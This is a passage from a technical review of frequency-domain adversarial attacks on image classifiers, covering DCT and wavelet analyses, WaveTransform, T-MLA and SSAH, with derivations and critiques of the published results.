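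Yin and colleagues also found that PGD perturbations moved to low frequencies when the network under attack was adversarially trained, and that their spectrum resembled that of natural images. When they added random noise from a narrow low-frequency range to CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. Wang, Yang and colleagues deleted one frequency at a time and measured how far the network's score for a class fell. Adversarially trained networks depended mainly on low frequencies, while ordinary ones also used middle and high frequencies.

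The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports more results of this kind. One study found that adversarial training greatly increases the size of the high-frequency change needed to fool a network but makes it more vulnerable to low-frequency changes. Another found that universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images, consist mostly of high frequencies.

Attackers who can't read gradients still use low frequencies to narrow the search. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a black-box attack, draws its random noise from the lowest quarter of the DCT frequencies along each axis. For a 224×224 colour image, this leaves 9,408 coefficients, or 6.25% of the total.

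### Why the dataset matters

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) report in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies adversarial examples occupy depend on the dataset. They found clear differences between models trained on CIFAR-10 and models trained on datasets derived from ImageNet. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither inherently high-frequency nor low-frequency, and call the belief that such examples are high-frequency noise a common misconception.

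*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) supports this with a sensitivity test. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, were vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations. Networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations than to high-frequency ones. The perturbations also depended on the network, shifting towards low frequencies when it relied more on them.

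Image size may explain part of the difference between datasets, because these papers measure frequency relative to the pixel grid, not to the object in the picture. In a 32-pixel-wide photograph of a bird, the finest possible stripes repeat every two pixels. In a 224-pixel-wide version, stripes of the same size on the bird repeat every 14 pixels, which is a seventh of the highest frequency the grid can represent. A network that responded to the same texture in both would look sensitive to high frequencies on the small picture and to fairly low ones on the large picture. None of these papers establishes how much of the difference between datasets comes from this effect.

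In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured networks' sensitivity to different frequencies by taking the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, which doesn't require running a particular attack. They found that networks were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on the dataset, training method and architecture.

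This makes any general rule about the "right" band doubtful, and some recent attacks don't follow one. Luo, Ge and colleagues disturb both low and high frequencies when they choose which internal features to attack. In their noise experiment, described in the first section, transfer improved as they widened the noisy region from the highest 40×40 frequencies to the highest 240×240, out of 299×299. The wider region covers about 64% of all coefficients, including most of the middle range, so the result supports disturbing many frequencies but doesn't show that the highest ones matter most.

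### What wavelets add

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, compared the wavelet sub-bands of clean and attacked images while designing a denoiser. They observed that most of the perturbation was in the three detail bands (LH, HL and HH) and that LL was less affected, but they give no figures. With an orthogonal wavelet, noise of equal strength at every frequency already has 75% of its energy in the detail bands, because they hold three quarters of the coefficients. The observation would be evidence that perturbations favor these bands only if their share were clearly above 75%.

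Zhang and colleagues made a much more detailed wavelet measurement. They ran FGSM and PGD against four networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, InceptionV3 and VGG16) on 1,000 test images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They then applied a three-level wavelet packet decomposition to each clean image and its adversarial version, which gave eight bands. A full two-dimensional decomposition would give 64, so they seem to have applied the transform along only one axis of the image.

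For each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean coefficients c and the adversarial coefficients c + n, where n is the perturbation in that band:

similarity = |c · (c + n)| / (‖c‖ ‖c + n‖)

A similarity of 1 means the two sets of coefficients are proportional, and lower values mean a larger disturbance. Averaged over all datasets, networks and attacks, similarity was lowest in the band daa, at 0.6473, followed by dad at 0.6915. Zhang and colleagues interpret daa as the high-frequency half of the low-frequency band aa. They therefore conclude that perturbations are mainly in the "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands", a finding they call counterintuitive.

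The conclusion depends on whether the first letter of each published label stands for the last split, as Zhang and colleagues say, or the first split, as in PyWavelets. Reversing the letters swaps aad with daa and add with dda, and leaves the other four labels unchanged. The table lists the eight bands from lowest to highest frequency and compares the two readings of the published averages.

| Band, labelled from the first split | Similarity if the published labels start with the first split | Similarity if they start with the newest split |
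|---|---|---|
| aaa (lowest) | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.9713 | 0.6473 |
| add | 0.9385 | 0.8506 |
| ada | 0.8994 | 0.8994 |
| dda | 0.8506 | 0.9385 |
| ddd | 0.7702 | 0.7702 |
| dad | 0.6915 | 0.6915 |
| daa (highest) | 0.6473 | 0.9713 |

In the middle column, similarity falls at every step as frequency rises, whereas in the right-hand column it goes up and down, and the highest frequencies are among the least disturbed. Eight values can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so a steady fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The same fall appears for every combination of network and attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the published labels do start with the first split, daa is the highest-frequency band and the result is no longer surprising.

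### A check on the labels

The averages also allow a test that makes no assumption about which frequencies should be affected most. This is useful because a steady fall is persuasive mainly to someone who already expects one. The test, which is not in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses only the fact that each band's coefficients split into two halves at the next level.

Let C be the energy of the clean coefficients in a band and N the energy of the perturbation there. Suppose that the perturbation is uncorrelated with the image within the band, so that c · n = 0. The formula for similarity then simplifies to:

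similarity² = C / (C + N)

An orthogonal wavelet preserves energy, so when a band splits into halves 1 and 2, C = C₁ + C₂ and N = N₁ + N₂. For the band before the split:

similarity² = (C₁ + C₂) / (C₁ + N₁ + C₂ + N₂)

This is a weighted average of C₁ / (C₁ + N₁) and C₂ / (C₂ + N₂), the squared similarities of the two halves, so a band's similarity must lie between those of its halves. The rule applies to each image, and to averages over many images if the same half is more disturbed in every image.

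The rule holds for all six bands that split further if labels start with the first split. For example, the similarity for band d (0.7826) lies between those for da (0.6755) and dd (0.8228). If labels start with the newest split, the rule fails for d, because both of its halves, ad (0.9267) and dd (0.8228), have higher similarities than d itself. It also fails for da (0.6755), whose halves would be ada (0.8994) and dda (0.8506).

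The perturbation may not be uncorrelated with the image, as assumed here, because an attacker computes it from the image. Correlation could push a band's similarity below those of both its halves, but only if the attack stretched the coefficients much more in one half than in the other. To get from 0.8994 and 0.8506 down to 0.6755, the attack would have to multiply the length of one half's coefficient vector by a factor at least four times as large as the other's. Uncorrelated noise that left similarities of 0.85 and 0.90 would lengthen the vectors by only about 18% and 11%. The re-reading can therefore be right even if the assumption doesn't hold exactly. It could still be wrong if the transform was far from orthogonal or if individual images behave very differently from the averages.

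The published paper's abstract and conclusion also suggest confusion over the labels. The abstract places the perturbations in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, but the conclusion places them in the "lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands". If the label starts with the first split, the conclusion's phrase matches a letter-by-letter reading of daa as one high-pass filter followed by two low-pass filters. But downsampling reverses the frequency order, so this sequence selects the highest band.

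Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later published a journal version in Chinese, titled (in translation) *A Frequency-Driven Black-Box Adversarial Attack Method*. In its abstract, they repeat the original claim more strongly, writing that perturbations are "predominantly concentrated" in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands. They also cite PyWavelets, whose labels start with the first split. If they used the same library for the 2024 analysis, this label order would explain the mix-up.

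### Relative noise is not the amount of noise

Correcting the labels doesn't show that the perturbations contain more energy at high frequencies, because cosine similarity depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the image content. For example, adding noise of 3 and −3 to a coarse band with clean coefficients 100 and 100 gives a similarity of 0.9996 between the clean and noisy coefficients. Adding the same noise to a detail band with clean coefficients 4 and 4 gives a similarity of only 0.8.

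Under the same assumption of uncorrelated noise, the published averages convert roughly into energy ratios. The perturbation has about 0.08% as much energy as the image in the lowest band and about 139% as much in the highest, an increase by a factor of about 1,700. If the noise were equally strong in all eight bands, the image's energy would have to fall by that factor from the lowest band to the highest, and about 97% of it would have to lie in the lowest band. This is plausible for photographs, because so much of their energy lies at low frequencies.

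The measurements of Zhang and colleagues and the relative cosine maps of Wang, Yang and colleagues are therefore compatible with the uniform spectrum that Yin and colleagues found for ordinary networks. To tell whether the energy of the noise n rises with frequency, a researcher would have to report that energy in each band without dividing by the image.

The band where ordinary noise stands out most is not necessarily the best one to attack. In the black-box attack that Zhang and colleagues built on their analysis, changes to aaa alone fooled ResNet-50 on 95.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 63.7% for changes to daa alone.

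## Gradient attacks on wavelet coefficients

An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can run FGSM or PGD on wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, as WaveTransform (Anshumaan et al., 2020) does. With an orthogonal wavelet such as Haar, the attacker gains nothing just by switching from pixels to coefficients. Knowing this makes WaveTransform's success rates easier to interpret.

### The gradient on coefficients

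Write the image as one long column x of n pixel values and the whole transform as an n×n matrix W, so that the coefficients are z = Wx. For an orthogonal wavelet, the inverse transform is Wᵀ, so x = Wᵀz. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small pixel change δ raises the loss by about gᵀδ. A change ζ in the coefficients changes the pixels by Wᵀζ, so it raises the loss by about:

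gᵀWᵀζ = (Wg)ᵀζ

The gradient with respect to the coefficients is therefore Wg, the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger derive the same result for the DCT. To restrict an attack to low frequencies, they transform the pixel gradient and drop the high-frequency coefficients.

Suppose the attacker now takes a plain gradient step of size γ on all the coefficients and rebuilds the image:

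Wᵀ(z + γWg) = x + γg

This is exactly the image that a plain gradient step on the pixels would have produced. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about any additive change. Because the transform is linear, adding noise to coefficients is equivalent to adding some other noise to pixels.

The result holds only for orthogonal wavelets. With a biorthogonal wavelet, the matrix S that rebuilds the image is not the transpose of the matrix that splits it. The coefficient gradient is Sᵀg, where g is the pixel gradient, so a plain step of size γ changes the pixels by γSSᵀg. Since SSᵀ is not the identity matrix, the step weights some frequencies more heavily than a pixel step would, even if the attacker did not choose to favour them.

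With an orthogonal wavelet, an additive gradient attack on the coefficients can differ from the same attack on pixels only if the attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, leaves out some frequency bands, or clips. WaveTransform does all three.

### Signs of coefficients and signs of pixels

FGSM and PGD use the sign of the gradient, and taking signs before a transform gives a different result from taking them after it. For example, if the pixel gradient of a 2×2 block is 5 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row, its Haar coefficients are LL = 3, LH = 3, HL = 3 and HH = 1. All four are positive, so a sign step adds γ to each. After the inverse transform, the top-left pixel is 2γ higher and the other three are unchanged, whereas FGSM would have changed all four.

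Of the 16 possible combinations of four signs, eight move a single pixel by 2γ and leave the rest of the block unchanged, and the other eight move all four pixels by γ. The budget normally limits the change to each pixel, and FGSM is the best linear step under that limit. A sign step on coefficients would be the best for the same reason if the budget limited each coefficient separately. In this block, keeping the top-left pixel within ε means setting γ to ε/2, which raises the linearised loss by 5ε, compared with 8ε for FGSM.

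The order of operations also matters when the attacker wants to stay within one band. Suppose the attacker removes the LL part of the same pixel gradient by subtracting the block's average, 1.5, which leaves 3.5 and −0.5 in the top row and −0.5 and −2.5 in the bottom row. The pixel signs are now one plus and three minuses. A step of ε along them has an LL coefficient of −ε, so taking signs puts back the band that the attacker removed. Maiya and colleagues note this effect in their DCT version of PGD. Their perturbations with an L-infinity limit are not strictly confined to the chosen frequencies, while those with an L2 limit are, because the L2 version doesn't take signs.

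If the attacker takes signs of the coefficients instead, any band that was left out stays at zero. Another solution is to take the signs of the pixel gradient first and then filter them. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) does this in tests on models that process both images and text. Each step follows these signs, projects the perturbation onto a frequency band and then enforces a budget of 8/255. On 400 samples, the attack succeeded 79.0% of the time with low frequencies and 82.3% with high ones. The final clipping can still put some energy outside the band, but the attacks remained well separated in the measured spectra.

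### Why a band limit can't beat FGSM on the linearised loss

A change δ raises the linearised loss by exactly gᵀδ. As the first section explained, the FGSM step of Goodfellow and colleagues achieves the largest increase possible within a pixel budget, which is ε Σ |gᵢ|. A perturbation confined to certain wavelet bands is still a pixel perturbation within the same budget, so it can't gain more. It can match FGSM only if it has the same sign as g at every pixel where the gradient isn't zero, and it will usually gain less. The following table gives the best change for the example block under each restriction.

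| Bands the attacker may change | Best change to top row | Best change to bottom row | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| all (FGSM) | +ε, +ε | +ε, −ε | 8ε |
| LL | +ε, +ε | +ε, +ε | 6ε |
| LH | +ε, +ε | −ε, −ε | 6ε |
| HL | +ε, −ε | +ε, −ε | 6ε |
| HH | +ε, −ε | −ε, +ε | 2ε |
| LH, HL and HH | +ε, +ε | −ε, −ε | 6ε |

Changing the norm doesn't help the attacker. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the best perturbation of a linear function under every p-norm. Under an L2 limit ρ, the best perturbation is ρg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient, and it raises the loss by ρ‖g‖. An attacker restricted to certain bands can use only g_band, the part of g in those bands, so the loss rises by ρ‖g_band‖.

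The L2 formula also implies that, for a linear loss, the squared length of the perturbation needed to raise the loss by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the share of the gradient's energy inside the permitted bands. In one of the C&W tests mentioned in the previous section, Guo, Frank and Weinberger kept only the lowest 1/64 of the DCT coefficients. If the gradient's energy were spread evenly over all frequencies, the mean squared change would have had to grow 64 times. It grew only about 2.5 times, from 0.0000278 to 0.0000694, and the attack still succeeded on every image. If the loss were linear, this would put about 40% of the gradient's energy in those coefficients. The figure is rough, since C&W takes many steps and the gradient changes between them, but it shows why a band limit can add little distortion when the attacker picks the right band.

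Real networks aren't linear, so a band-limited attack with many steps could succeed where FGSM or even PGD fails, but an attacker has no general reason to expect this. The reason for restricting bands has to be something the linearised loss leaves out, such as transfer to other models, resistance to defences, or how easily people and software can detect the change.

### WaveTransform step by step

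Anshumaan and colleagues let the attacker choose any set of first-level sub-bands. The budget ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314, and the step size on coefficients is 0.05. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Apply the DWT to the noisy image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen bands, working back through the network and then through the inverse transform.
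4. Add 0.05 to each chosen coefficient with a positive gradient and subtract 0.05 from each one with a negative gradient.
5. Rebuild the image with the IDWT, then clip each pixel value to stay within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
6. If the network misclassifies the result, stop and return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the clipped image.

If 20 gradient steps fail to fool the classifier, the attack restarts from the original image with fresh noise, for up to 20 runs in total. An image counts as correctly classified only if all 20 runs fail, which amounts to 400 gradient steps.

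The paper's general formula doesn't quite match this algorithm. The formula includes a target label t, which would suggest a targeted attack, but the algorithm is untargeted because it raises the loss on the correct label. The formula also penalizes the size of the perturbation, but Anshumaan and colleagues set the weight of that penalty to zero because clipping already limits the noise. The algorithm differs from PGD mainly in that it takes the sign of the gradient with respect to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels.

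The step size is large for this budget. With Haar and a single band, each step moves every pixel by 0.025, about 80% of the budget. If the attacker changes all four bands, each step moves either all four pixels in a block by 0.05 or one pixel by 0.1. The permitted range, from −ε to ε, is 0.063 wide, so a move of 0.1 is always clipped and a move of 0.05 usually is. After clipping, the four-band version closely resembles PGD with very large steps.

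### Accuracy by band

Anshumaan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Multi-PIE (face photographs of 337 people) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They attacked ResNet-50 on the first three and a small network of their own on Fashion-MNIST. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Bands attacked | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Multi-PIE | Fashion-MNIST |
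|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.38 | 75.29 | 99.41 | 87.88 |
| LL | 3.11 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 59.04 |
| LH | 7.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 78.51 |
| HL | 6.56 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 72.73 |
| HH | 13.77 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 80.56 |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 70.04 |
| all four | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 58.36 |

Changing the coefficients in any single band is enough to fool an undefended ResNet-50 on most images. On CIFAR-10, attacks on HH, the least effective band, still succeeded on about 85% of the images that the network had classified correctly. LL was the most effective single band on that dataset, and the comparison is reasonably fair because all four bands have the same number of coefficients. Attacking the three detail bands together was more effective than attacking LL, but it gives the attacker three times as many coefficients to adjust.

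Tiny ImageNet and Multi-PIE provide little evidence about which band is best because nearly every attack on them succeeded. The Multi-PIE test set has 3,557 images, so the differences in that column amount to one or two images.

Fashion-MNIST is the exception. Changing all four bands lowered accuracy only to 58.36%, a success rate of about 34% on images that were correctly classified before. Changing LL alone lowered it nearly as much. Anshumaan and colleagues suggest that clothing pictures contain little texture or shape for the attack to exploit, and also point out that the network is much shallower than ResNet-50. Both the images and the network changed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The paper also gives no PGD result on Fashion-MNIST, so it is unclear whether the wavelet attack was weak or the network was harder to fool at this budget.

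The choice of wavelet mattered less than the choice of frequency band. Anshumaan and colleagues compared Haar, Daubechies (orders 2 and 3) and biorthogonal wavelets, and found Haar the most effective on every dataset and network. Its advantage on Fashion-MNIST was at least 1.61%.

The paper doesn't explain why, but the fixed step size may be part of the reason. With Haar, a step on one band moves every pixel by the same amount. Longer filters overlap, so neighbouring coefficients can reinforce each other at one pixel and cancel at another, and the attack uses its pixel budget unevenly. The paper's zero-padding at the image border could also hurt longer filters more, since Haar needs no padding when the image has an even number of rows and columns.

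### Why the bands aren't cleanly separated

The "HH only" attack in this table also changes the other bands, partly because it starts from random noise. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, every pixel value has an expected squared change of ε²/3, and an orthogonal transform spreads that energy evenly over the coefficients. An attack on a single band therefore starts with, on average, 75% of its perturbation energy in the other three.

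The gradient steps don't change that noise directly, but clipping can remove it. In an attack on LL with Haar, three steps in the same direction would move all four pixels in a block by 0.075, more than the width of the permitted range. All four then end up at the same limit, which removes the noise in the detail bands. But if the gradient changes sign, or the network misclassifies the image after one or two steps, some of the noise remains in the final image.

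Clipping also moves energy between bands, and this would happen even if the attack started from the clean image. Suppose the attacker changes the three detail bands, and all three coefficients of a block have positive gradients. Adding 0.05 to each gives these pixel changes:

top left: (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.075

top right: (0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.025

bottom left: (−0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.025

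bottom right: (−0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = −0.025

The changes add up to zero, so LL is untouched so far. But 0.075 exceeds the budget, and clipping reduces it to 0.0314. The LL coefficient of the clipped perturbation is:

(0.0314 − 0.025 − 0.025 − 0.025) / 2 ≈ −0.022

Each detail coefficient shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.028. The coarse band, which the attacker meant to leave unchanged, now has about 17% of the perturbation's energy in this block.

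Every combination of the three signs causes the same problem, because one pixel always moves by 0.075 and the other three move by 0.025 in the opposite direction. An attack that starts from the clean image therefore changes LL in every block on its first step.

A second step with the same signs makes the leak worse. The top-left pixel stays at the limit, while the other three reach −0.05 and get clipped to −0.0314. LL is now −0.0314, and the three detail coefficients are each 0.0314. LL therefore holds a quarter of the energy, the same share as in noise spread evenly over all four bands.

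Clipping a perturbation in a single Haar band to the budget keeps it in that band, because every pixel in a block changes by the same amount, up or down, and the whole pattern shrinks evenly. Single-band attacks still leak into other bands because the random start makes pixels reach the limit at different times, and because pixel values are clipped at pure black and pure white.

The leak into LL probably contributes little to the attack's success. Its direction depends on the signs of the detail coefficients, and the attack doesn't use the gradient of LL when it changes only the details, so to a linear approximation the leaked part could lower the loss about as easily as raise it. Still, the 1.03% accuracy for "high" bands doesn't isolate the effect of high frequencies. Measuring that effect would require starting from the clean image and keeping the perturbation inside those bands.

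For the block above, multiplying all four pixel changes by 0.0314/0.075, or about 0.42, brings the largest one within the budget and keeps LL at zero, but the other three pixels then use only a third of their allowance. For a single Haar band, it is enough to limit each coefficient to 2ε, as in the second section. With an L2 budget, shrinking the whole perturbation by one factor is the correct projection, so only clipping to the valid pixel range can cause a leak.

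*Frame the adversary* (2026) makes a related criticism of wavelet, cosine and Fourier attacks, which it describes as versions of PGD with an orthogonal transform added. It argues that the usual pixel-norm limits don't fit the geometry of the transform, and that these methods don't clearly define the set of perturbations they project onto. In WaveTransform, for example, the user intends to change only the chosen bands, and no pixel by more than ε, but the clipping step enforces only the pixel limit.

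### Comparison with pixel attacks

On CIFAR-10, WaveTransform reduced accuracy to 0.16% when it attacked all four bands, compared with 0.06% for PGD and 46.27% for FGSM. On the ImageNet validation set, accuracy fell from 76.13% to 0.05% under WaveTransform, 0.01% under PGD and 8.2% under FGSM. Anshumaan and colleagues conclude that their attack surpasses existing attacks or performs comparably. On both datasets, it surpassed FGSM, which takes one step, and was very slightly weaker than PGD.

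This is about what the derivation predicts, since the four-band version is close to PGD with a different choice of signs. But the test is weak evidence of which attack is stronger, because both nearly reached the maximum possible score. Of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, about 25 were still classified correctly after WaveTransform and 5 after PGD. The budgets may also have differed slightly. Anshumaan and colleagues give 8/255 as the budget for all attacks, but 0.03 in the comparison with PGD and FGSM. If PGD had the smaller budget, it did slightly better despite the tighter limit. A difference would be easier to see on adversarially trained networks, which kept more than 60% accuracy under WaveTransform.

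The WaveTransform paper also compares its attack with an earlier one by Ud Din and colleagues, which hides one picture in the wavelet coefficients of another. The attacker tries different hidden pictures and keeps the one that fools the network most often. On ImageNet, the best hidden picture had a fooling ratio of 84.77%, against 99.95% for WaveTransform. WaveTransform should have some advantage, because it computes a new perturbation for every image from the network's own gradients.

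The 99.95% also seems to be the error rate, not the fooling ratio, which Anshumaan and colleagues define as the share of images whose predicted label changes. It is exactly 100% minus the accuracy of 0.05%, so it appears to include the 23.87% of images that ResNet-50 misclassified before the attack. WaveTransform stops as soon as the label is wrong, so it doesn't need to change the label on those images. Its success rate on images originally classified correctly is still about 99.9%, so this possible mistake doesn't change which attack performed best.

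### Transfer between ResNet and DenseNet

Anshumaan and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made on one CIFAR-10 network would also fool another. They used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with each serving in turn as source and target. On clean images, ResNet-50 was 94.38% accurate and DenseNet-121 was 94.76% accurate.

The paper's figure caption gives 43.02% for ResNet-50 and 47.82% for DenseNet-121, while the text gives 51.36% and 46.94%. The two numbers for each network add up to its clean accuracy (43.02 + 51.36 = 94.38 and 47.82 + 46.94 = 94.76), so one must be the accuracy that remained and the other the percentage points lost. The wording doesn't make clear which is which, although the caption reads more naturally as the remaining accuracy. On either reading, the transferred images fooled the second network roughly half the time.

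This is far below the white-box success rate of over 99%, but still useful to an attacker who can't query the target. Transfer was weaker on Multi-PIE, where examples made on a ResNet reduced the performance of an Inception network by 26.77%.

Anshumaan and colleagues argue that their examples transfer because different networks learn similar high-level features from low frequencies. They report that changing low-frequency bands hurt the second network more than changing high-frequency ones, and that changing both hurt it most. These findings are hard to reconcile with the 51.36% for ResNet-50, which they attribute in the text to an attack on the high bands. That figure represents the larger of the two drops if the caption gives the remaining accuracy.

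The bigger gap is the lack of transfer results for PGD between the same two networks. Transfer of around 50% could be typical for any iterative attack at this budget on CIFAR-10, so the experiment gives no evidence that working on wavelet coefficients improved it. WaveTransform also returns the first image that fools the source network, and that image may have only just crossed the boundary between two labels. Continuing to raise the loss might have produced examples that transferred more often.

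### Later versions

Later attacks mostly still add a perturbation to the coefficients, but change how the attacker chooses the bands or the step. *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging* (Najafi, Morsali and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about detecting attacks on networks that grade brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease. It uses three attacks, called DWT-FGSM, DWT-PGD and DWT-Auto-PGD. All three update only the low-frequency band and combine it with the image's original details.

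DWT-FGSM takes a single step. With Haar, this would move all four pixels in each block up or down together, which amounts to FGSM at half the image's resolution. DWT-PGD repeats the step and is essentially WaveTransform with LL as the only chosen band. DWT-Auto-PGD also adjusts the step size according to how the loss changes, a method borrowed from Croce and Hein's version of PGD. This should help because a fixed step of 0.05 is large compared with a budget of 8/255. Maiya and colleagues had earlier combined AutoAttack with the DCT in a similar way.

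The published accuracies don't show how much the self-tuning helped. Najafi and colleagues left 37% of their test images clean, divided the rest equally among seven attacks, including ordinary FGSM and PGD, and reported one combined accuracy for each network and budget. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 94.7% on clean images, 51.57% under attack at 4/255 and 47.05% at 8/255. It is unclear whether the last two figures include the clean 37%. If they do, ResNet-50 classified only about 19% of the attacked images correctly at 8/255, rather than 47%. In either case, the figures don't show whether DWT-Auto-PGD was better than DWT-PGD or whether either was better than plain PGD.

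Srivastava, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler wavelet attack in an appendix to *VERITAS*, their work on recognising AI-generated images of 32×32 pixels. The attacker selects coefficients from the first few levels of the transform, adds ε times their raw gradient and rebuilds the image. The attack takes a single step, without reducing the gradient to its sign or clipping the result. It is more flexible than WaveTransform in that the attacker can choose several levels rather than one. Srivastava and colleagues credit the method to the wavelet packet attack by Zhang and colleagues, although that attack, unlike this one, doesn't need the target's gradients.

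By the derivation above, the VERITAS attack becomes an ordinary gradient step on the pixels when every coefficient of an orthogonal transform is selected. Its ε multiplies the gradient instead of limiting the size of the perturbation, as the usual budget does. If the gradient has a length of 0.1 and ε is 0.03, the perturbation has an L2 length of 0.003, compared with 1.74 for an FGSM step at 8/255 on an image of this size. If the network is very confident, its gradient is close to zero and the attack would hardly change the input. Dividing the gradient by its length would fix this and give the best step within the chosen bands under an L2 limit, using a linear approximation of the loss.

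Kalmykov and colleagues take the equivalence between adding to coefficients and adding to pixels as a reason to stop adding. In T-MLA, an attack on neural networks that compress images, they replace each coefficient w with:

sign(w) · log(exp(|w|) + n)

Here n is the number the attacker adjusts by gradient descent. For small n, a coefficient w changes by about n · exp(−|w|), so large coefficients change much less than small ones. With three levels of Haar and pixel values from 0 to 1, the coarse coefficient of a mid-grey 8×8 block is 4, so it changes by about 2% of n. A detail coefficient near zero changes by nearly the full n. The formula therefore mostly protects the coarse band, even if the attacker doesn't exclude it. Kalmykov and colleagues also limit n separately at each level instead of clipping pixels to a budget. This avoids the leak from budget clipping, though they still clip pixels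 to the valid range before compression.

The T-MLA paper compares its attack with PGD on three compression networks and reports that T-MLA makes much smaller changes to the input. On one network, the altered image had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 55.8 decibels with T-MLA and 40.2 with PGD, where higher means closer to the original. But PGD also did far more damage to the compressed image, which had a ratio of 8.9 decibels, compared with 25.0 under T-MLA. The T-MLA loss function targets about 55 decibels before compression and 25 after it, so the attack hit its targets. These results don't show that T-MLA would change the input less than PGD at equal damage, and they don't measure success rates against a classifier.

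*Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (2023) produces extra training images with a different rule, in which the attacker multiplies each coefficient by 1 plus a small number. For the block of 10, 8, 6 and 4 from the second section, raising every coefficient by 5% adds 0.7 to LL, 0.2 to LH, 0.1 to HL and nothing to HH, which was zero. Large coefficients therefore change the most, the opposite of T-MLA. A flat patch of sky has detail coefficients of zero, so this rule can't add texture to it, while a plain sign step would change those coefficients as much as any others.

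## Attacks that protect the coarse band and change only fine detail

WaveTransform changes wavelet coefficients directly. An attacker can instead change pixels and use the wavelet transform only as a constraint, to keep the changes out of the coarse band. Luo, Lin and colleagues do this in SSAH (semantic similarity attack on high-frequency components), which combines an attack on the network's internal features with a wavelet penalty on changes to the coarse image.

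### Comparing features instead of labels

A classifier such as ResNet turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer converts the features into a score for each label. SSAH compares two images by the cosine similarity of their features and does not use the final layer.

The attacker works on a batch of images. For each altered image, let s_self be its similarity to its own original, and s_far its similarity to whichever other image in the batch it resembles least. The basic loss is:

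max(s_self − s_far, 0)

Lowering this loss moves the features away from those of the original image and towards those of the most dissimilar one. It is a hinge loss, so it stays at zero once s_self is no larger than s_far. The formula doesn't use labels, so the attacker can use a network trained on different categories from the target's. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an image to use in place of the most dissimilar one.

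Luo and colleagues then weight the two similarities:

loss = max(α · s_self − β · s_far, 0)

α = max(s_self − m, 0)

β = max(1 + m − s_far, 0)

The weights are called self-paced because each one shrinks as its similarity approaches its goal. Before any change, s_self is 1, so with the default m = 0.2, α starts at 0.8. As the altered image becomes less like the original, α falls.

The weights also make the attack stop earlier. If s_far is 0.2, the unweighted loss reaches zero only when s_self falls to 0.2, but the weighted loss reaches zero when s_self is about 0.56. This probably explains why the weights reduced the size of the perturbations in the ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. It also explains why a large m weakens the attack. At m = 0.4, the weighted loss would reach zero when s_self is about 0.73, and success on CIFAR-10 was only 82.02% even without the wavelet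 penalty.

### The penalty on coarse changes

To limit changes to the coarse image, Luo and colleagues rebuild the original x and the altered image x′ from their LL bands alone. If φ stands for this reconstruction, the penalty is:

D = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁

The L1 norm sums the absolute differences over all pixel values. The full loss is the feature loss plus λD, with λ = 0.1.

SSAH uses the Haar wavelet, so φ replaces each 2×2 block with its average. Because the transform is linear, the penalty for a block is the absolute value of the sum of its four pixel changes. The following changes, measured in brightness steps, have the same energy but different penalties.

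| Change to top row | Change to bottom row | Energy | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | +2, +2 | 16 | 8 |
| +4, 0 | 0, 0 | 16 | 4 |
| +2, +2 | −2, −2 | 16 | 0 |
| +2, −2 | −2, +2 | 16 | 0 |

Changes that cancel within a block add no penalty, while brightening the whole image even slightly adds a large one. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, raising every value of a 32×32 colour image by one brightness step would add 3072/255 × 0.1, or about 1.2, to the loss. By comparison, the feature loss starts at no more than 0.8 if the similarities aren't negative.

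Because D is a sum over pixels, the same λ weighs 49 times as heavily on a 224×224 ImageNet image as on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image. The measured effect was also larger on ImageNet, where the penalty cut the average coarse change from 1.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.07 to 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

Luo and colleagues show that the penalty moves perturbations out of smooth backgrounds and into edges and busy textures. Suppose brightening a block of sky by one step would lower the feature loss by 0.001. The penalty would be 0.1 × 4/255, or about 0.0016, so the change would raise the total loss. On the edge of a feather, brightening the top two pixels and darkening the bottom two might lower the feature loss by only 0.0005, but this change incurs no penalty, so the total loss would still fall.

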